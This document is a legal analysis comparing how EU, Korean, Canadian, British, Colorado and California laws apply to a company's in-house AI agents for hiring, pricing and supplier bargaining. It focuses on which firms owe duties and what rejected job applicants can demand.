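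The bargaining agent is outside Annex III when it deals with companies. The employment entries protect people, but the lamp maker with eleven employees is a business negotiating over lamps. No entry covers contracts between businesses in general. The Act requires companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, but this requirement does not limit the terms the agent may seek.

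The draft is less clear about suppliers who work alone, and Halden is likely to have some among its 900. The entry on recruitment also covers self-employed people competing for work. A system that compares tenders is not high-risk merely because one comes from a sole trader, but it may be if it in effect selects or excludes the person rather than the proposal. If Halden's agent decided not to renew a freelance photographer's contract because it rated her unreliable, that would probably count as excluding the person.

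The entry on managing work could apply too. It covers decisions about the terms of work-related relationships, including pay, and the draft extends this to self-employed people whose situation is comparable to that of employees. This may include a van driver who delivers mainly for Halden. The agent could therefore be high-risk when it negotiates the driver's rates but not when it negotiates the price of lamps. Since the Act classifies a system by its intended purposes, Halden would have to treat the agent as high-risk or not use it for negotiations like the driver's.

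### Who is the provider of a configured agent?

Halden made its hiring agent by configuring a model maker's language model. It can be said to have developed a new AI system from that model, just as a carmaker that buys engines still makes the car. Halden would then be the provider under the ordinary definition.

The answer is less certain if Halden started from a complete system, such as a general-purpose office assistant, and told it to rank applicants. Under Article 25, a company other than the original provider takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, or substantially modifies it and it remains high-risk. It also takes on those duties if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk.

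If the assistant's maker never intended it for hiring, Halden changed its purpose and became the provider. But the maker's marketing may have included hiring from the start. The European Commission proposes in its draft that a system presented as useful for almost anything also has high-risk purposes, unless its provider consistently excludes them. A line in the terms of service excluding them is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that the standard may be hard to meet, since many providers advertise their products for recruitment.

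If the assistant was already high-risk when Halden got it, Halden did not make it high-risk by using it for hiring. The maker then remains the provider and Halden is only a deployer, unless Halden also rebranded or substantially modified the assistant. So the more carefully a maker excludes hiring, the more likely Halden is to take over the provider's duties. A maker that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses does not even have to give Halden its technical documentation, so Halden may have to vouch for a system it cannot fully examine. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle some of this.

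Who the provider is matters less to the applicant than one might expect, because the duties owed directly to the people affected fall on deployers. Halden is a deployer whether it built, configured or bought the agent.

### What the applicant gets

A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties may protect applicants by making the agent better, but they do not entitle any applicant to a particular result. The provider of a hiring system checks its own compliance, without an outside inspector.

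Before putting a high-risk system into service, its provider must register it in an EU database that is largely open to the public, which could help outsiders find out that the system exists. This helps outsiders more when a company builds its own agent than when it licenses one. If Halden is the provider of the hiring agent, an applicant could look it up in the database. If Halden licensed a vendor's product, the entry would be in the vendor's name and would not normally show that Halden uses it.

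As a deployer, Halden must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent and monitor how it works. Article 26 also requires it to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. According to a recital, this notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The notice does not have to include an applicant's score or how she compared with others.

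Article 27 requires some deployers to assess in advance how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights. They have to identify who is likely to be affected, what harm the system could do and what they will do if it happens. The duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of the credit and insurance systems in Annex III. A city council that screens applicants with AI therefore has to do this assessment, while Halden does not, although it may reject far more people.

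Article 86 lets an applicant ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Halden must then explain the agent's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law, such as the data protection rules on automated decisions, does not already provide it.

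This would help the applicant in thirty-first place. She could learn that the agent ranked her, that nobody read her application, and perhaps that a gap in her employment history counted against her. But Halden does not have to reconsider her application, and she would not know whether the agent treated similar gaps differently in other people's applications.

The shopper and the lamp maker have no right to an explanation under this article, because the agents that affected them are probably not high-risk. Halden could base a shopper's price on a detailed profile of her habits without having to explain the price under the AI Act.

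Any person or company with grounds to think that someone has breached the Act can complain to a national authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the article does not guarantee an individual remedy. Authorities can fine deployers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 26. The Act does not set a specific fine for refusing an explanation under Article 86, so the penalty depends on national law. The Act itself does not award the applicant compensation in either case.

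### Why most of this has to wait

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU gave final approval to a postponement in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

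The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Companies that follow the standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Without them, a company like Halden would have had to work out for itself what counts as, for example, adequate data quality.

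The delay covers the notice in Article 26 and the impact assessment in Article 27. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the Commission's draft treats that classification as postponed too. An applicant whom Halden rejects today therefore probably cannot rely on that right. She can already complain to an authority, but only about rules that apply now, such as the bans.

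Some applicants may have to wait much longer. Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission's draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, when the duties were originally due to start. A hiring agent that Halden launched in 2025 clearly predates the cut-off, so the high-risk duties will not apply to it, even after December 2027, unless Halden significantly changes its design. A competitor that launches an identical agent in 2028 will have to comply from launch.

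## Which AI laws bind suppliers but not companies that only use AI?

South Korea's AI Basic Act, as the responsible ministry interprets it, is the clearest example. The Act came into force on 22 January 2026 and lists hiring and lending among the uses of AI that can seriously affect people, but its duties fall on businesses that provide AI to others. A company may not have to tell applicants that it used AI to reject them.

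Korean legislators borrowed heavily from the EU AI Act, which covers deployers and systems that a company builds for its own use. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) traces how Korea's Act came to exclude most companies that only use AI. Park, a law professor in Seoul, is not neutral, because Park belongs to the presidential AI council, which wants the government to amend Korea's Act, and led the drafting of an early version of the council's proposals.

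### Four roles

Article 2 of the Act defines the people and companies involved:

- An AI developer develops AI and provides it.
- An AI-using business operator provides AI products or services by using AI that a developer provided.
- A user receives AI products or services.
- An affected person is someone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights are significantly affected by AI products or services.

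Developers and AI-using business operators owe nearly all the duties. Before they provide AI, they must check whether it is "high-impact", which depends on its field of use and the risk to people. If it is, they must manage its risks, plan how to explain its results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. They must also tell users in advance when a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI.

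Affected persons get much less. Article 3 states as a principle that they should be able to get a meaningful explanation of an AI system's result, but it does not require any particular company to provide one. Article 35 requires businesses only to "endeavor" to assess how high-impact AI will affect people's fundamental rights, and the ministry cannot fine a business for failing to do so.

### How an employer becomes a user

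Suppose Halden opens an office in Seoul and licenses a finished screening tool from a vendor. Halden is not a developer, because the vendor made the tool. It meets one half of the definition of an AI-using business operator, because it uses AI that a developer provided. But the Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for the Act, puts more weight on the other half, which is whether the company provides AI products or services, and Halden does not.

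The ministry's guideline excludes from the definition companies that use AI internally to develop what they need for their own business. It also excludes companies that provide customers with the results of using AI. Under this second exclusion, a bank or hospital may have no duties either, because the borrower receives a loan decision and the patient receives a diagnosis, not the AI itself.

Halden, the bank and the hospital have all received an AI product from a vendor, so the ministry counts them as users. The vendor must therefore protect them. Park compares the result with EU law for a hiring tool that passes from a vendor through a reseller to an employer:

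| Who | EU AI Act | Korean Act, as the ministry interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Provider, with most of the duties | Developer and AI-using business operator, with duties |
| Reseller | Distributor, with lighter duties | AI-using business operator, with duties |
| Employer | Deployer, with duties | User, whom the Act protects |
| Applicant | Affected person, whom the Act protects | Affected person, with almost no protection |

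According to Eichen, a lawyer who summarised the guidelines in 2026, AI-using business operators must let users object to decisions and ask for explanations, and must have procedures for compensating them. Oddly, if the employer is the user, the employer rather than the applicant can object to the tool's ranking of that applicant. The guidelines recommend that vendors consider affected people too, but Park points out that vendors usually have no contact with those people, so they have to imagine how customers might use a tool and whom it might harm.

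### When there is no vendor

If Halden built the hiring agent itself, no vendor would owe any duties. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, raised this problem at a seminar in November 2026 (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang gave the example of a lender that screens loan applications with AI it developed itself. The lender could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and is therefore neither a developer nor an AI-using business operator. If that argument held, the lender would have no duty to tell applicants about the AI. Kang did not say the argument was correct, but asked the government to rule it out.

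The argument works because the definition of a developer requires both developing AI and providing it, and the lender only develops it. The lender is not a user either, because nobody supplied it with the system. In-house AI could therefore leave outsiders worse off than licensed AI, since a vendor at least has to manage the risks of its product.

Halden's actual hiring agent, which it configured from a general-purpose model, is a harder case. Eichen notes that, under the guidance, an operator becomes a developer if it integrates such a model into a high-impact system. Halden seems to have done this, but it could still argue that it has not provided the agent to anyone.

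### When hiring counts as high-impact

Even a company that the Act covers may avoid the main duties, because using AI for hiring does not automatically make a system high-impact. Under the guidelines, the system must also be one that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. Eichen explains that a system is generally not high-impact if someone with proper authority reviews its output and makes the final decision. It is more likely to be high-impact if the review is a formality. Park summarises the hiring category more narrowly, as covering only fully automated hiring.

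The test gives different results for Halden's agent depending on the applicant. A recruiter considers the top thirty, but the rejection of the rest looks fully automated. The European Commission's draft guidelines avoid this difficulty by treating any such ranking system as high-risk. In Korea, the ministry said in January 2026 that few systems besides highly automated self-driving cars were then high-impact.

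The duty to give notice also has an exception for AI that a business uses solely for its own internal purposes, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by the law firm Shin & Kim. Halden might describe screening applicants as internal work, although the people it rejects are outside the company.

### Why the ministry chose this interpretation

Park says the ministry worried about imposing duties on companies in every industry and about overlap with existing laws. Other governments were also moving towards lighter regulation. Some Korean politicians wanted to postpone the Act, but a bill to delay it by three years failed. The ministry then narrowed the Act's scope through a decree and guidelines, which did not need parliament's approval. The ministry calls its approach the minimum necessary regulation.

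The concern about overlap is reasonable for banks and hospitals, which already have specialised regulators, but it is less convincing as a reason to give the employer the protection meant for people. Park suggests that the ministry's history played a part, since its AI division grew out of a telecoms regulator. Telecoms law protects customers, including businesses, from powerful network operators. But an employer that licenses hiring software can usually protect itself in its contract with the vendor, while an applicant has no contract with the vendor.

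### Lawyers disagree about employers

Some commentators think the Act covers more companies than the ministry does. *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an early analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, treated the two kinds of business as developers and deployers. Rhim, in *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, advises multinational employers that they may be covered if they deploy AI tools that materially affect people's rights. Eichen thinks the Act covers companies that use off-the-shelf AI to provide services, and that they probably have to give notice when the system is high-impact.

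이 (2026) argues in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that a company does not become an AI-using business operator merely because its staff summarise internal documents with AI, but that it should look more closely at AI that influences decisions on hiring, loans or insurance.

Park thinks the current law is badly designed and that the ministry misinterprets it. The phrase "by use of" fits a company that deploys AI better than one that makes or resells it, and the legislators were following an EU law that covers deployers. The ministry's guidelines do not bind courts, so a judge could agree with Park.

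The broader interpretation would probably help borrowers and patients more than job applicants. A bank that uses AI to assess loans provides a service to the borrower, so a court could call that an AI service without straying far from the law's wording. An employer less clearly provides a service to an applicant it rejects.

### Criticism from both sides

Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported that civil-society groups called the planned regulation "virtually non-existent". They complained that hospitals, employers and banks would not have to explain their use of AI, and that the high-impact category was too narrow. For example, the robotic patrol dogs that Hyundai Steel had deployed at a plant in Dangjin were unlikely to count as high-impact, although critics saw them as a way to monitor workers. Oh Byung-il of the Digital Justice Network,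 a campaign group, objected that the Act bans no uses of AI.

In October 2026 a federation of large companies asked for 19 changes to the Act, according to *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026). It objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI for customers, so it evidently does not assume that in-house AI is exempt.

Enforcement is weak even against companies that the Act clearly covers. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry has also suspended fines and most investigations for at least a year, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations.

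### Proposed amendments

In its action plan, finalised in February 2026, the presidential AI council told the ministry to amend the Act so that it protects affected persons instead of users, and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. These changes would address the main problem directly. The ministry set up a 50-member study group in March, and a drafting group began work in September, according to 이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. The ministry planned to pursue the reform in the last quarter of the year, but parliament does not appear to have changed the definitions by early December.

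The amendments in force since 21 July deal with other matters, namely public bodies' purchases of AI and support for vulnerable groups, as 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports.

Members of parliament proposed nine more amendments between late June and early August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would add AI that significantly influences job placement, task allocation and personnel management to the high-impact list. Another would require businesses to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Expanding the list would not help a worker whose employer only uses AI, because the employer would still have no duties under the Act.

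A separate law in preparation has a similar limitation. *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장* (서, 2026) describes proposals to presume a business at fault if its AI agent causes harm by acting without the user's confirmation. This would help someone whose own shopping agent bought the wrong thing, but it is not designed for a supplier negotiating with Halden's agent.

### What Korean data protection law adds

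An applicant in Seoul may be better protected by the Personal Information Protection Act, which applies to Halden because the company handles her data, whether or not it provides AI. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 has given people rights over fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties. Companies must also publish the criteria and procedures they use for such decisions.

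The applicant can refuse the decision unless Halden processed her data with her consent, because the law required it, or because it was necessary for a contract or for steps she requested before one. If she refuses, Halden must either not apply the decision or have a person decide again. Job applications could easily fall under one of the exceptions. Even then, she could still ask for an explanation, submit comments and have Halden consider whether to take them into account.

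These rights apply only to fully automated decisions. The applicant in thirty-first place can probably use them, because nobody read her application, but someone whom the recruiter rejected after reading the agent's assessment probably can't. Borrowers have additional rights under Korea's credit information law, which lets them ask whether a lender assessed them automatically and request a new assessment. Both laws protect individuals, so the lamp maker has no rights under either if it is a company.

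### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, from which Korea took the term "high-impact", would have covered Halden. The Act would have made a business responsible for an AI system if, in the course of international or interprovincial trade, the business designed or developed the system, made it available for use or managed its operation. Halden would therefore have been responsible both for an agent it built but never supplied to anyone and for a licensed agent it only operated.

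A business responsible for a high-impact system would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results. If it managed the system's operation, it would also have had to publish a plain-language description of how it used the system. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, but in 2023 the government proposed including hiring decisions. Job applicants would not have gained a right to sue, because the bill left enforcement to the government. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

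### California's rule on internal use

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, expressly covers internal use but does little for most outsiders. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state.

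A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack by the model or its escape from its developer's control. If a large AI developer used an unreleased model to screen job applicants or set payment terms for suppliers, the law would cover that use, but unfair rejections or harsh terms would not be a catastrophic risk, however many there were.

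The law does not cover Halden, because Halden has not trained a frontier model. California has separate rules for more ordinary harm from automated decisions. Like Colorado's, these rules depend on the decision made about a person, not on the model's size.

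## What do laws triggered by a decision about a person require?

Some laws apply when a company uses a machine to make an important decision about a person, whether or not anyone sold the machine. They cover Halden's hiring agent, and typically give the applicant a right to a notice, an explanation and a chance to have a human review the decision. Such laws are already in force in the EU and Britain, and Colorado's and California's take effect on 1 January 2027. They don't give the applicant a right to the job, and they offer the shopper and the lamp maker very little protection.

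### The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most of its duties on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use personal data. Halden is the controller when it ranks applicants, even if another company wrote the software. The regulation covers what a company's EU offices do with personal data, wherever the people concerned live. An applicant in Leeds whose application went to Halden's Dublin office can therefore rely on the GDPR, although she may be unable to use the rights in the AI Act.

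Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Under Articles 13 to 15, the company must also tell people that it makes such decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

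One of the GDPR's examples is online recruitment without human intervention, which fits the case of the applicant in thirty-first place. Halden would probably reply that it needs the ranking to choose whom to employ. In their guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities accept that argument for an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post. The argument is much weaker for an employer with 200 applications, which a recruiter could read in a few days.

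Halden might instead have a recruiter approve every rejection, so that the decision was no longer solely automated. According to the same guidelines, this works only if the recruiter has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers each case, so approving 170 rejections in ten minutes would not be enough.

### When a score is already a decision

The European Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A bank received the score of an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, and refused the loan. When OQ asked SCHUFA about the score, it disclosed the number and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the bank had made a decision.

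The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The court interpreted "decision" broadly because, if only the bank's refusal counted, the agency would not owe OQ an explanation, and the bank generally would not know how the agency had worked out the score.

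If Halden bought scores from an outside company, the judgment could make that company answerable to applicants too. With an in-house agent, Halden both scores applicants and decides whether to reject them, so it cannot send them to someone else for an explanation. The judgment also weakens the argument that the agent merely advises a recruiter. If recruiters almost always reject the applicants with the lowest scores, a court might treat the score as the decision. That would extend *SCHUFA* beyond its facts, since the case involved two separate companies. The court in *SCHUFA* also did not say how often a human must depart from a score before the score stops being decisive.

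### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because CK had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the check. The authority responsible for enforcing that ruling refused to enforce it because it considered that the company had already done enough. A court in Vienna then asked the Court of Justice what CK could demand.

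The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. But it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Halden might, for example, tell the applicant in thirty-first place that she would have ranked nineteenth without the two-year gap in her employment history.

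A company cannot refuse an explanation just by calling it a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Austrian law generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret, but the EU Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

The judgment may be hard to apply to an agent built on a large language model. If Halden asked the model why it ranked someone thirty-first, it might give a fluent answer that does not describe how it reached the ranking. Halden could more usefully rerun the application without the employment gap, several times if the results vary, and report the difference. This would not fully explain how the model works, but it would show the applicant what counted against her.

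If a company breaches an applicant's rights under the GDPR, she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, and may be able to claim compensation. Authorities can also fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act's right to an explanation probably does not apply yet, so the GDPR is currently the main source of that right for applicants in the EU.

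### Looser rules in Britain, and perhaps in the EU

The delay to the AI Act came from the "digital omnibus", a set of proposals to simplify EU digital law. The part that became law in July 2026 did not change Article 22. A separate European Commission proposal from November 2025 would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Halden could then use the contract exception for 200 applications as well as for 20,000. It would still have to let applicants contest the result and request human intervention.

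Britain has gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law from February 2026. For most automated decisions, companies no longer need one of the three exceptions and can usually rely on their own legitimate interests. The old restrictions still broadly apply to decisions that use sensitive data. If an applicant in Leeds said an illness caused her employment gap, and the agent took that into account, Halden would probably have to comply with those restrictions.

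The British Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a token check does not count. After a significant decision of this kind, the company must give the person information about it and let her make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Most applicants in Britain therefore still have the right to complain about an automated rejection, but they no longer have the protection of a general presumption against it.

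### Which decisions count in Colorado

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that a company uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. It excludes calculators, spell-checkers, databases and tools that people use only to summarise or organise information.

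The decision must also be consequential, meaning that it concerns a person's access to, selection for or pay in one of seven domains: education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Decisions on prices and other terms count only if they are likely to seriously limit, delay or change a person's access to one of these domains.

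Furniture is not on the list, so Halden can quote two neighbours in Denver different prices for a table without coming under the law. Refusing to let one of them pay in instalments could bring it under the law. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the implementing rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), includes instalment plans in its definition of a financial or lending service.

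Finally, the technology must "materially influence" the decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or narrowing the options. Halden's hiring agent plainly influences the decision when it rejects everyone below thirtieth place. It may also do so when a recruiter reads its score before turning down one of the top thirty. Halden may avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by showing that a human really made the decision, but that would not exempt it from Colorado's law if the score still affected the result.

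### Not a developer, but still a deployer

Colorado's law defines a developer as anyone who develops, sells, licenses or otherwise offers a covered system. It excludes a company that develops and uses a system "for internal purposes" and does not make it available to another person for use in consequential decisions. Development and use by affiliates count as internal, so Halden could probably share its hiring agent among its subsidiaries without becoming a developer.

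The definition of a deployer has no such exclusion and covers anyone doing business in Colorado who deploys a covered system. If Halden screens applicants in Denver with an agent it built itself, it has all of a deployer's duties, even though it has none of a developer's.

This makes sense for most of the developer's duties, which are to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data, known limitations and proper supervision, because Halden has no customers to tell. But it also means that nobody has to document this information for an in-house agent. Halden only has to keep, for three years, the records it reasonably needs to show that it complied with the law.

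Halden's actual hiring agent, which Halden configured, may have no developer in the legal sense. The law excludes an earlier developer if an unaffiliated company changes what the system is for, so the model maker may not count as one either. Halden would then be the only company with duties to the applicant under this law.

One disclosure clause fits in-house agents badly. On request, a deployer must disclose details such as a system's name and the sources of its data, but only to the extent that the developer gives it the necessary information. Halden might argue that it need not disclose anything because it has no outside developer. A court would probably reject this, since the limit seems to protect companies that depend on an uncooperative vendor, and Halden already has the information. In any case, under the August draft, a deployer fails to comply if it cannot explain how the technology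 influenced a decision.

### Notice, reasons and a second look

Before using the agent, Halden must tell applicants that the agent will play a part in a consequential decision. A prominent link on the application page is enough.

If the result is bad for the applicant, Halden has 30 days to send her a plain description of the decision and the agent's role in it. The message must also explain her rights and how to find out more about the system and the data it used. The August draft would also require Halden to give reasons, which the statute does not expressly require. A vague reference to "internal standards" would not be enough, and employers would have to explain any inference behind the decision. For example, an employer that turned someone down because it inferred her social class from her job history and address would have to say so. If a score was a principal reason, the applicant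 would be entitled to see it.

In one of the draft's examples, a system picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the employer sends notices to the other 77. Because the system used data from a credit reporting agency, federal law already requires notices, and the employer can combine the two. By the same reasoning, everyone below thirtieth place in Halden's ranking should get an explanation, including people whose applications no human read.

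The applicant can then ask how to obtain and correct the data that Halden used. If the agent misread the date she left her last job, Halden would have to correct it. But she cannot demand that Halden correct an opinion, prediction or score, so she has no direct right to a higher rank.

She can also ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and must look at the main evidence and not simply accept the machine's output. This could help her more than the explanation, because someone would finally read her application. But Halden has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define. If 500 applicants asked for reviews, Halden might argue that it could not reasonably do them all. The law also does not require Halden to keep the job open in the meantime.

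### Who enforces the law, and who bears the cost

The applicant cannot sue Halden for ignoring these duties. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce them, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting, if a fix seems possible. The attorney general does not have to give that time to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the grace period provision expires in 2030. For the budget year that began in July 2026, legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 to implement the Act, assuming the work would require two-fifths of a full-time employee.

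People keep their rights under other laws, such as those against employment discrimination. Under the Act, neither using automated technology nor complying with the Act is a defence to a claim under those laws. In discrimination cases under state law, courts must divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame.

The Act also restricts indemnities, which are contract terms that make one party cover another's legal liability. A vendor of hiring software and an employer that uses it cannot make each other pay for their own part in unlawful discrimination. The restriction does not apply to a developer whose customer uses a system for something the developer never intended, as long as the developer has met its duties under the Act. A model maker that ruled out hiring in its terms could therefore probably still make Halden cover its costs. The restriction helps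 the applicant only indirectly, by giving companies that expect to pay for their own mistakes more reason to prevent them.

### What the 2024 Act would have required

Colorado had passed a broader law in 2024 but never implemented it. That law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act, Publishes Draft Rules* (2026), the new law dropped that duty, along with mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

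The difference matters more for in-house agents than for licensed ones. Under the 2024 Act, a company that built its own system was both developer and deployer. It had no customers to prepare documents for, but it owed the duty of reasonable care. Now Halden has no duty under the Act to test its agent before using it. If the agent systematically marked down older applicants, the new law would entitle each of them to an explanation after the rejection, but it would not require Halden to look for the pattern, which no single explanation would reveal.

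The new law also applies only when the technology's output affects the outcome of a decision, whereas under the 2024 Act the output only had to be capable of altering the decision. The new law also removes legal services from the list of domains.

### California's narrower test

California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. They are part of the state's consumer privacy law, which covers job applicants as well as customers. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, they apply only to companies that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado's law has no such thresholds. It also covers some data that California's rules exempt, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

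California's rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company falls outside them if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules therefore cover the applicant in thirty-first place, but not someone whom a recruiter rejects after reviewing the agent's assessment in this way.

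People whom the rules do cover get more protection in some respects than they would in Colorado. Before using the technology, a company must explain how it works and what will happen to people who opt out. Afterwards, people can ask the company how the technology processed their information and what output it produced. The company must generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules also require a risk assessment, which Colorado's new law does not.

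Halden may nevertheless not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal. A company is exempt from both requirements if it uses a hiring system solely to assess people's ability to do the job, and the system works for this purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Applicants would still be entitled to the notice and information.

| | EU | Britain | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a human decision take a company outside the rules? | Yes, unless the human relies too heavily on a score | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful | Not if the output still affects the outcome | Yes, if the human analyses the case and can change the result |
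| Decisions covered | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Seven domains | Five domains |
| Human review after a rejection | Generally yes | Yes | Where commercially reasonable | An appeal or opt-out, with an exception for some hiring tools |
| Can the person sue over a breach? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### The argument over Colorado's rules

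The attorney general's office published the draft rules in August, revised them on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026) confirms that the state must adopt rules before 1 January. The statute does not make the law's start date depend on the adoption of these rules, although Davis Polk describes it as doing so.

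Businesses object most to the low threshold for influence. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wants the rules to presume that a general-purpose AI tool does not trigger the law if a human keeps full authority over the decision. This would spare companies from sending notices whenever a manager consults a chatbot. But it would also make it easy for Halden to avoid the law, since its recruiter has full authority to read the application in thirty-first place but never does. Even California's narrower test requires the human to analyse the case as well as have authority over it.

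By contrast, the October draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter may read everything independently and reach the same conclusion as the software, and this will happen more often the more accurate the software is.

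Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But a company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. The company has the records that would show this and the applicant doesn't, so placing the burden on the company seems reasonable, especially since the consequence is a notice and perhaps a review, not a finding of discrimination.

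The Chamber also opposes making companies name every source of the personal data they used, including a data broker's own sources, and would prefer categories such as "public records". Tracing sources can be difficult for a company that relies on several vendors, but an applicant cannot learn from a category which database contains the error that kept her from getting an interview. The duty should be lighter for many in-house agents. If Halden's agent reads only application forms and Halden's own records, Halden can easily name its sources.

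Another complaint is that companies will get the final rules only shortly before they have to comply. The attorney general's office responded that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw replies that this statement does not bind the office later, and asks for at least twelve months. The statement also means that applicants should not expect much enforcement in 2027.

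Civil-society groups think the drafts are too weak. In October, EPIC, a privacy group, called them a positive step but warned that many provisions would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility. The statute gives some grounds for that concern, since it does not let applicants sue and makes human review depend on what is commercially reasonable. The attorney general cannot remove either limit by rule.

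### Federal challenges to state laws

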